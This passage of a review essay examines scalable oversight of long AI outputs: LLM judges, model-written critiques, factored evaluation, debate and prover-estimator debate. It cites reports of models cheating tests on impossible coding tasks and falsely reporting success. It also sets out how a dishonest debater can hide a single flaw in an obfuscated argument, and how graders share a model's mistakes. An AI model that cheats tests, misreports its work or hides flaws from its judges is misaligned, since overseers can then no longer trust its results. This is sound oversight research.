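where c is the share of wrong solutions that the system catches and f is the share of correct ones that it throws away. Suppose 5 percent of the solutions are correct and f is 5 percent. With the three catch rates for the competition problems, an expert has to read about 13, 7 and 3 solutions for each correct one. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on problems whose answers they knew. On new problems, the same threshold might throw away more correct solutions.

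OSVerify has also worked outside benchmarks. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. It helped settle three open conjectures in the Langlands program by checking the work of an agent that solves mathematics problems, and experts have confirmed the proofs.

Scoring by the worst error would be harder for a summary of a novel than for a proof. A careful reader can notice a missing case in a proof because it leaves a gap in the argument, but a summary that omits a murder central to the plot can still read well. A summary with one serious mistake may also still be useful, so scoring by the worst error would rate most summaries as worthless. Only five of the 130 summaries in FABLES would have avoided that rating.

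### How reliable are the judges?

All these methods end with a model giving verdicts, but most tests of model judges use answers of only a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 cases with outputs averaging 9,250 tokens. The outputs include research reports, scientific surveys, systematic reviews of medical studies, stories and long chains of reasoning. Experts supplied the correct verdicts.

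Each judge worked with no help, a rubric, a reference (such as a correct answer or an expert's report), or both. The table shows average accuracy in percent and excludes the stories, which had no references.

| Judge | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 53.5 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
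| GPT-5.2 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8 | 41.7 | 47.4 | 55.5 |

A judge could score below 50 percent without doing worse than a coin toss, because rating two reports equally counted as wrong when the experts preferred one of them. Even so, the judges were unreliable, and a reference usually helped more than a rubric. That is discouraging for oversight, because a reference exists only if someone has already done the work.

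The averages hide large differences between tasks. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47 to 71 percent, and the six other judges also improved. On the systematic reviews, where the judges had to choose the more insightful review, all seven did worse with a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (2026) suggests a reason: rubrics direct attention to qualities their writers thought of and away from those that experienced people recognize but can't easily list.

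LongJudgeBench put the whole rubric into one prompt, so it doesn't test whether judging each criterion separately would have been better. The usual argument for separating them is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores for unrelated qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges take one criterion at a time for this reason. But each verdict can still be wrong, and more criteria mean more chances of a mistake. Qian and colleagues' judges found the exact set of violated criteria in at most 42 percent of the edited answers in all three procedures. That standard is strict, since a judge that was right about each of 20 criteria 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right in 36 percent of cases.

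Most of the evidence for splitting comes from comparisons with weaker alternatives. In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single number. A strong model that reads the whole answer is harder to beat. Dhole and colleagues had GPT-5.5 pick the better of two answers without a rubric, and it was right 64, 90 and 79 percent of the time on three datasets. Separate verdicts on human-written criteria reached 52, 76 and 62 percent, but they came from a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, so the gap may reflect the judges more than the method.

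Splitting an output works best when each part has its own evidence and is much easier to judge than the whole, as with proposed errors in a proof. Claims about the mood of a novel meet neither condition.

### When every part is correct

The parts of a long output can each be correct and still not fit together. A travel plan may list a real train and a real flight, with the train arriving an hour after the flight leaves. A checker who looks up each booking separately will approve the plan unless they think to compare the two times.

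A text can also mislead without containing an error. Take the story in which Clara burns the letters, Ruth watches, and their father sends Ruth away. A summary might say, "Ruth is in the house when her mother's letters burn. Her father sends her away." Every claim is true, so the summary's FActScore would be 100 percent, but nearly every reader would conclude that Ruth burned the letters. *SoK* treats this as a limit on formal fact-checking in general, because readers can infer more than the statements mean. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of distortion by language models, draws on research into how people mislead by selecting, framing and ordering facts.

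Missing qualifications have a similar effect. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines what happens to the facts in a news article when several models discuss it. It finds that even when many facts survive, the loss of caveats or counterevidence can make them misleading. To detect this, the researchers gave a model all the article's facts and the surviving ones, and asked whether the surviving ones would give a reader a significantly wrong idea of the event.

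Judging the whole output requires the complete list of facts. For a news article, that list fits on a page, but Deng and colleagues' trees for novels contained about 1,400 key facts per book. A judge who relied on that list would again depend on a model's account of each chunk.

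## Do people judge long work better when it is split up for them?

In most of those tests, the judges were models. When the judge is a person, help could save time, uncover more errors, or make the final verdict more accurate, and it may do one without the others. For example, a person might find ten clumsy sentences in a summary but miss that it names the wrong murderer, and so approve it.

### Judges who each saw one step

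In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people could jointly evaluate an argument about a text if each of them saw only a small piece. The texts were film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert, meaning someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

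The judges never saw the review. Some read the claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was. At least four people judged each step, and the step failed if the 25th percentile of their estimates was below a threshold. A claim passed only if all its steps did. For example, if four judges put a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 percent, so with a threshold of 50 percent the step and the whole claim would fail.

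| What the argument contained | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 11 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 11 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and the 55 percent comes from their rejecting almost every claim. People who saw the full argument but hadn't read the review accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones.

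These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the results. For the full argument, the chosen setting passed a step if every judge gave it at least roughly 23 percent. Accuracy was 59 percent with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, and 55 percent with the median and a threshold of 75. The results depended so much on the setting because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read, including most of the false claims.

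Other features of the design made the experiment hard to learn from. The same person wrote the claim and the case for it, worked for the organization, and had instructions to pick claims that suited an argument with two levels. The judges' instructions changed during the experiment. Judges who weighed subclaims could also read more text, up to 600 characters compared with 400 for those who had only quotations. Even so, the results didn't establish that two levels worked better than one, which is the most important thing to show in support of recursive decomposition.

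At the setting with 59 percent accuracy, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the excitement was about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert had no way to point this out, because every rebuttal had to be a quotation and missing evidence is hard to quote.

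Half of the 12 true claims that failed at this setting had ambiguous or indirect evidence. In one review, a paragraph describes a woman's bad encounters, including one with a stranger who spoils the novel she is reading. The paragraph is favorable to the film only when read as a whole. Human judges had the same trouble here that models have with resentment that builds slowly over a novel.

Owain Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether this was the final update.

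### Repairing a model's steps

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes later work at the same organization, in which people repaired the steps a model took to answer questions about research papers. A developer ran the system on papers with known answers, picked out the wrong results, and looked through a record of every call to the model to find the step that had failed. The developer then fixed that step by splitting it further, adding examples or changing the instructions.

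The original system chose the most relevant paragraph of a paper and wrote an answer from it. When the question was whether a medical trial had used a placebo, it got 14 trials wrong, and in all 14 the first step had missed the clearest passage. So the developers had the model check every paragraph and combine the answers.

| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
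| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to a treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The last row is the most convincing because the team reused the method from the row above in a field it wasn't designed for. The first row shows how hard it is to guess which split will help. The developers also added steps that followed their own reasoning, in which the model listed the groups in each trial and checked whether one had received a placebo, but these steps contributed almost nothing. A simple keyword search reached 94 percent on the same task, although it could describe the placebo in only 10 percent of cases.

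The developers always had the correct answers, so they knew which outputs were wrong before looking at any of the steps. Someone checking a summary of a novel they haven't read doesn't have those answers. Reppert and colleagues also had no comparison group working without the record of steps. Their results show that people can use visible steps to improve a system, but not that the steps help people judge an answer they can't otherwise check.

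### Do critiques help people find more errors?

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that people find more errors with help. The team trained a model at OpenAI to write short critiques of summaries. When one summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, for example, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. This is close to the help that Leike and colleagues had imagined.

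Labelers received a passage of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens and a summary of one aspect of it, and wrote down as many flaws as they could find. Some also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. Those who saw critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. For summaries written by the same model, the share in which labelers found any flaw rose from 54 to 78 percent with critiques, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too.

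A longer list might only mean that labelers had accepted bad critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a subtle flaw and record what it was. Labelers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent with it. The people who had planted the flaws also considered 71 percent of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73 percent from unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as good as the others. Still, even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws, in passages short enough to read in full.

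Four years later, *ExCritique* (2026) reported a similar result for an interactive tool for examining AI-written explanations. In a controlled study with a short time limit, participants identified more problematic examples with the tool than with a simpler one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) is weaker evidence for this claim. It describes AI-written reviews at the AAAI-26 conference and a test with planted errors, but a model decided whether each review had identified the error. The test didn't measure whether human reviewers noticed more.

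A critique can help only with a flaw that the model puts into words. Saunders and colleagues looked for flaws that their model could detect but didn't describe, by using it in two ways to choose the better of two answers. In the first, the model gave each answer a score for how likely it was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The measure is

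gap = quality of answers chosen by score − quality of answers chosen by critique

A positive gap suggests that the model's scores reflect problems missing from its critiques. The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same as models got larger. It was also positive for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for addition and a reading test, where a reliable check of each critique gave the second method an advantage.

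For oversight, a positive gap could mean that a model gives a piece of code a bad score because of a security hole but doesn't point out the hole in any of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues note that the gap could also arise because the score reflects the writing style of a labeler whose answers tend to have flaws, without the model identifying any particular flaw.

### Do people reach better verdicts?

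Saunders and colleagues had first tried a test closer to a final verdict, in which labelers chose the better of two answers. The researchers took the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate, while critiques written by the model led to a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The team gave up on this test because detecting an effect took much more labeling.

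Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether adding critiques of critiques helps. Their first experiment used 32 people with bachelor's degrees, multiple-choice exam questions and no AI. One person answered a question. A second saw two such answers with the reasoning behind them, critiqued them and gave a new answer. A third saw the two answers and two critiques before answering. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent at the first stage to 83 percent at the second and 91 percent at the third.

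By the last stage, though, five people had worked on each question, so Wen's team compared that stage with majority votes that took about the same total effort. On average across five subjects, judging critiques scored 4.5 points higher than a vote among plain answers, but only 1.6 points higher than a vote among first critiques. Each subject had 64 questions, so 1.6 points is about one question per subject. Reading other people's reasoning seems to help, but there is little sign here that a second round of critiques adds much.

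The team then had Qwen2.5 models write the answers and critiques for harder exams on which the models outscored the annotators. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Exam and model size | Model alone | Person alone | Person with answers | With critiques added | With critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46 | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63 | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
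| English, 7B | 52 | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72B | 66 | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

People who could see the models' answers did better than they had alone, and better than the models' first answers. This is the best evidence here that help improves verdicts. It is much weaker evidence for recursion, because the deepest level did worse than the one before it in three of the four rows.

Wen and colleagues left out any question that a model always got right or always got wrong, which also made the task easier. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, a person comparing two of its answers sees no disagreement and has less reason to be suspicious. A supervisor of a strong model would most need help with those questions.

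In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) kept cases in which the model was confidently wrong, and their results were less encouraging. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its answers were right 75 percent of the time. In the first study, 192 people answered two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, and then discussed them with a model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the model's own. Participants who had also read the model's arguments for both options did better when its answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

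The second study is closer to task decomposition. Each of 106 people used the internet to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each question. Half of them received a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," one suggestion was to look up the exact meanings of two verbs.

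People with the smaller questions got 73 percent right, and people without them got 74 percent. A separate group of ten people who did their research without AI also got 73 percent. Anyone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75 percent.

The smaller questions may just have been poor. Experts thought only about 40 percent of them were likely to guide a non-expert productively. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it, but the difference disappeared in a second wave with revised instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers. A better split might still help, but the study shows that a sensible-looking list of subtasks can fail to help even when people have time, internet access and a reason to be careful.

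The researchers also found that people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after checking it online, even when it was wrong. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what you already believe. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming each one may make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. This is a danger for any method that has people verify an output part by part.

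Related work suggests that judges also go wrong in other ways. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who rated a paper using the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Ratings of a single paper are very little evidence, but the four may have agreed more closely because they read the same critique, and their agreement does not show which ratings were right.

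Simple arithmetic explains why accepting every answer is so hard to beat. Suppose a model gets a share q of two-option questions right. A judge catches a share c of its wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share f of its right ones. The judge's accuracy is

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)c,

which is higher than q only if

c / f > q / (1 − q).

When the model is right 75 percent of the time, a judge has to catch wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones to be more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. When the model is right 95 percent of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19, so a judge who rejects 5 percent of the right answers has to catch more than 95 percent of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy isn't always the right goal, since catching one dangerous answer can be worth many false alarms. But help that lets judges find more errors can easily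 make their verdicts less accurate if it also leads them to reject more right answers.

In an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, published in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a model answered hard questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and accepted the model's answer otherwise. This works well only as long as people know things the model gets wrong, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

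### Does splitting up the work save time?

The evidence that help saves labelers time is limited. In an early version of the critique experiment, labelers took 6.3 minutes per summary with or without eight critiques from the model, although they found more flaws with the critiques. Saunders and colleagues found that labelers worked faster with critiques when they only had to choose between two answers, but in the same test, the gain in accuracy from model-written critiques could have been due to chance.

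In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the last person to work on a question often finished sooner than someone starting from scratch. On Chinese reading comprehension, people took 17.8 minutes on average to answer a question alone and 10.3 minutes when given two earlier answers and two critiques. Four other people had already worked on the question, so the total time was much higher. The saving is more meaningful when a model does the earlier work, because that takes less human time. With the larger Qwen model, answers and critiques cut the time for an English question from 22.4 minutes to 15.5, but for a mathematics question only from 23.2 to 21.3.

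Ought's method took far more work than reading the text. It collected about 32 judgments for each claim with subclaims, even though the reviews fit on a page. That was reasonable for testing whether the idea could work at all, but the method could only save work on much longer texts.

The book project still has the largest time saving, but its labelers made their comparisons without checking the book. Saunders and colleagues had people judge summaries against the original passages, but they acknowledge that there was little time to save because the whole task took at most about ten minutes.

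## What does success on books show about amplification at scale?

Wu and colleagues wrote that their general techniques could apply to any task, although their way of splitting applies only to summaries. One of their examples of work that people can hardly supervise is a summary of a whole subfield of science. Getting from novels to that subfield, and from there to systems far more capable than the people supervising them, takes an argument like this:

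1. The time a person needs for each label stays the same as the whole task grows.
2. A model trained on the easier parts also does the harder parts well, so people don't have to label everything.
3. When the result is wrong, a person can trace the error to one part and check it there.
4. Repeating these steps therefore extends reliable supervision to work that nobody could judge directly.

The last step is the induction argument from 2018. The book experiment provides evidence for the first three.

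### How far the evidence goes

Labelers took about as long to compare summaries at the top of the tree as at a leaf, because the program limited the length of every input, which more or less guaranteed this result. Limiting length limits the time needed to judge summaries because most of the effort goes into reading, but a single line of a proof can take an expert a week to check. Constant time per label also doesn't mean constant quality, and labels from the upper levels brought no measurable improvement.

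The second step has better support, since training on the first subtree carried over to whole books. But the researchers know this only because people read the 40 test books. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, that nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task that nobody can evaluate.

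Wu and colleagues say that a person with the tree can trace a fact back to the text if the fact is relatively isolated. Romeo's poison is one example. Resentment that builds over a whole novel has no single source, and an omission leaves no sentence to trace. A person also has to suspect that a sentence is wrong before tracing it.

### What made books easier

A book has an order and chapter breaks, so the researchers knew how to split it before anyone had read it. A subfield of science has no such order or breaks, so someone would have to decide which papers belong together and which disagreements matter, and making those decisions is much of the work of summarizing it.

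People could also read the books, which is how the team found mistakes such as a summary saying the wrong girl died in a crash. If a system's work is too difficult for anyone to understand, its supervisors can't check it this way.

The models were weaker than the labelers, who could understand any sentence in a summary. Wu and colleagues add that people can decide fairly easily what makes a good summary, but may disagree about good behavior on more complicated tasks.

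Finally, the models' mistakes were mostly unintentional, such as mistaking an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal. Because each task was rewarded separately, a model could not increase its reward by deliberately making a mistake on a leaf task to help itself on a higher-level one.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of more capable systems to be harder to catch, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. There are already signs of less innocent errors. According to system cards from spring 2026 that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 percent of attempts at impossible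 coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

Even an honest and capable helper may be unable to find an error that it knows is there. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into it in 2020 while testing debate, a method in which two debaters argue for different answers and a less expert judge picks the winner. The debaters split their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until the judge can check one.

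One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. The debater therefore splits the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither part contains a factor, choosing the dividing point so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims of the form "there is no factor in this interval", and exactly one of them is false.

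The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so they know the argument has a flaw. To locate the flaw, they would have to narrow down the factor, and no publicly known method can do that in practice for a number this large. If they guess at each split, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

The judge can't find the flaw with a few checks either. Real intervals would still be far too large to search, but suppose the judge could check 20 of the 1,024 claims. They would have about a 2 percent chance of finding the false one. A judge who began at even odds between a sound argument and one with a single flaw would be only 50.5 percent confident that the argument was sound after finding all 20 claims true. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the flaw, they would have to check 973 claims.

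Rejecting every argument of this kind would also rule out many good ones. A long, correct proof looks almost the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks is right and the opponent insists there is an error somewhere but can't say where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. But they give a recipe that works on other subjects. To defend a false claim F, pick some claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argue for two things:

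- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first statement is wrong, and the second counts as true in formal logic. If A is true, the first is right and the second is wrong. Either way, exactly one statement is wrong, and a person who can't determine whether A is true can't tell which one. The debater can then split each statement again in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano found that they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions in their experiments, and saw no easy way to find the flaw short of checking every claim. Honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. However, Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

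They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. The earlier comparison between debate and PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, they say, debate can essentially support only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify fully.

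*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it is often impossible to write out the entire argument, which would avoid the problem. The version of a computation that a person can check may be too long for an AI to produce, even if the version the AI uses is short.

Amplification has the same weakness. A bad split contains questions that the model can't answer, and a person can't always tell it from a good one without checking the whole tree. This problem couldn't arise in the book experiment, because a fixed program made the splits rather than a model that might choose misleading ones. Books are also short enough to search in full. A claim such as "nobody mentions the will again" may depend on every leaf, but a labeler could read all the leaves of an average book in a little over eight hours.

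### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and can bet that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. This repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim.

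At the bottom, the prover's reward is

reward = a(v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability and v is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The bet a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator gets the opposite reward.

In the RSA example, the estimator knows that the number isn't prime, so it gives the prover's main claim a probability of 0. It gives each half of the range a 50 percent chance of containing no factor, because exactly one of those two claims is false. When the prover picks a half and splits it, each part gets 75 percent, and after ten rounds each part gets 99.9 percent. If the prover then bets "too low", it usually wins about 0.001, but in one case in 1,024 it loses about 0.999. Its average gain is zero, and betting "too high" is no better.

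In higher rounds, the prover earns a reward for finding an inconsistency between the probability of a claim and the probabilities of its parts, but there is none here. The prover also gets a small reward if its opening answer agrees with the estimator's estimate, so it earns more by answering that the number isn't prime.

A similar method could apply to code review. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a large change but can tell which parts look risky. If the estimator gave those parts low probabilities, the prover would have an incentive to supply tests.

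Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, averaged over the questions, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from gaining more than a small amount. It needs only somewhat more computation than the prover, but it must be able to call on the prover's abilities. For an honest prover to win, several more conditions have to hold:

- The prover must be able to answer every question in its own split correctly.
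- People's judgments at the bottom must be right.
- The argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

Stability has an exact definition. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

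For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the worst case, a random quarter of them is wrong each time. Each favorable study is then wrong with probability 0.25 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a chain of q steps that must all hold, if one random step fails each time, each step fails with probability only 1/q but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is q.

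The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the split. At a depth of 3, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The smaller this reward is, the more precise the estimator has to be, and its computation grows with the square of the precision. For a chain in which every step must hold, the method saves nothing over checking the whole argument. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for 3 subclaims and about a billion for 10, so each split has to produce only a few.

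If no stable argument exists, arguing for a false claim still brings no advantage, but arguing for a true one may also fail. This failure is safe, but we don't know how often the method would be useful. In a novel, the growing resentment that the 2021 system missed may have a stable argument, because dozens of scenes support it. Oddly, the identity of a murderer may lack one if it rests on a single detail, such as which guest is left-handed.

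So far the reply is a theorem about idealized models. A July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. The theorem is real progress on keeping dishonest arguments from winning, but it doesn't show that the questions people most need answered have stable arguments.

### When the parts still need judgment

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan that would rely on oversight more heavily than any book summary does. AI systems would do most of the research on whether the next, more capable system is safe, leading to an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

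Splitting this assessment produces some easy questions, such as whether a piece of code runs, and some harder ones, such as how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller one deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about the answer to that, and a mistake could invalidate every conclusion based on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that recursive reward modeling, amplification and debate all assume that one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly.

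They concede that splitting a task still helps as long as people can judge each subtask more easily than the whole. That condition held for most of the book tree, but they consider it an open question how far it holds for safety research.

Combining the answers is a separate difficulty. In one example, AI systems write ten papers, each providing evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low. But if they all assume the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, all ten may fail together, even though nobody made a mistake in any one of them.

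Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the odds of scheming are even at the start. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the system isn't scheming and has a 50 percent chance of being reassuring if it is. Ten independent reassuring papers lower the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would be reassuring either way. The probability of scheming becomes

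(0.8/1,024 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.8/1,024 + 0.2) = 0.167,

or about 17 percent. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

Correlated evidence was not a problem when combining summaries of a book. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols can't handle it satisfactorily. That may be slightly too strong for prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives one joint distribution over all the subclaims and so can represent a shared weakness. For ten papers, however, the distribution covers 1,024 combinations of answers. The guarantee also requires only that the prover can't tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, so an assumption shared by both models could go unnoticed.

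A person could avoid much of the problem by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust the system that chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having a system write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and its success would determine their score. This resembles testing a book summary by answering questions from it, and it could lose the same things.

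### Graders that share a model's mistakes

Models increasingly do the grading as well, and a grader can't correct a mistake it shares. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how training can make this worse. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favored the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent.

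Other models then judged the same answers. The table shows how many of the wrong ones they accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

After training, the last three judges agreed on 55 percent of the wrong answers, compared with the roughly 47 percent expected if they had made their mistakes independently. Using all three as the training signal made this worse, and they then jointly accepted 73 percent of the wrong answers. A larger judge that took no part in training accepted 85 percent, up from 56.

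Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, about 84 percent of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 9 points. This fits, since the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where people would also most want help with checking.

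Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's works well for some tasks. With this requirement, the judge accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when it was merely told to recompute the answer. But the judge could solve 93 percent of these problems itself. In a programming test, the same requirement helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of the smallest judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, so it can't be used for summaries.

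The same weakness affects attempts to measure progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, divide a training judge's error into a systematic bias b and random noise. If λ is the degree to which a second grader shares that bias, the second grader will on average overstate the improvement by

λ(b_after − b_before).

If training raises b by 20 points by producing answers that exploit the bias, a grader with a λ of 0.5 will overstate improvement by 10 points, even on new questions. Estimating λ requires comparing the grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, and open-ended tasks often have no such reference.

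Picking a judge model from a different company doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 to 41 percent. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, with especially similar errors among models that share a developer or architecture.

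### What keeps its value if the method doesn't scale

For tasks that a person could judge with enough time, splitting the task still cuts the time needed for each label, by a factor of about 50 for novels. Wu and colleagues also note that a person can use the lower-level summaries to write the next one quickly, which is useful when a model keeps getting it wrong.

A tree of summaries also helps an editor or a lawyer check a summary. If a summary of a long court case includes a surprising date, they can trace the date down the tree to the page it came from. This is useful whether or not the method works for systems more capable than the person checking.

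Novels are also still good for testing oversight. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments in which experts know the right answer and non-experts try to reach it with help. With a new novel, the experts are people who have read it. Researchers can then see at which level of the tree a mistake appeared and whether the people checking noticed it.
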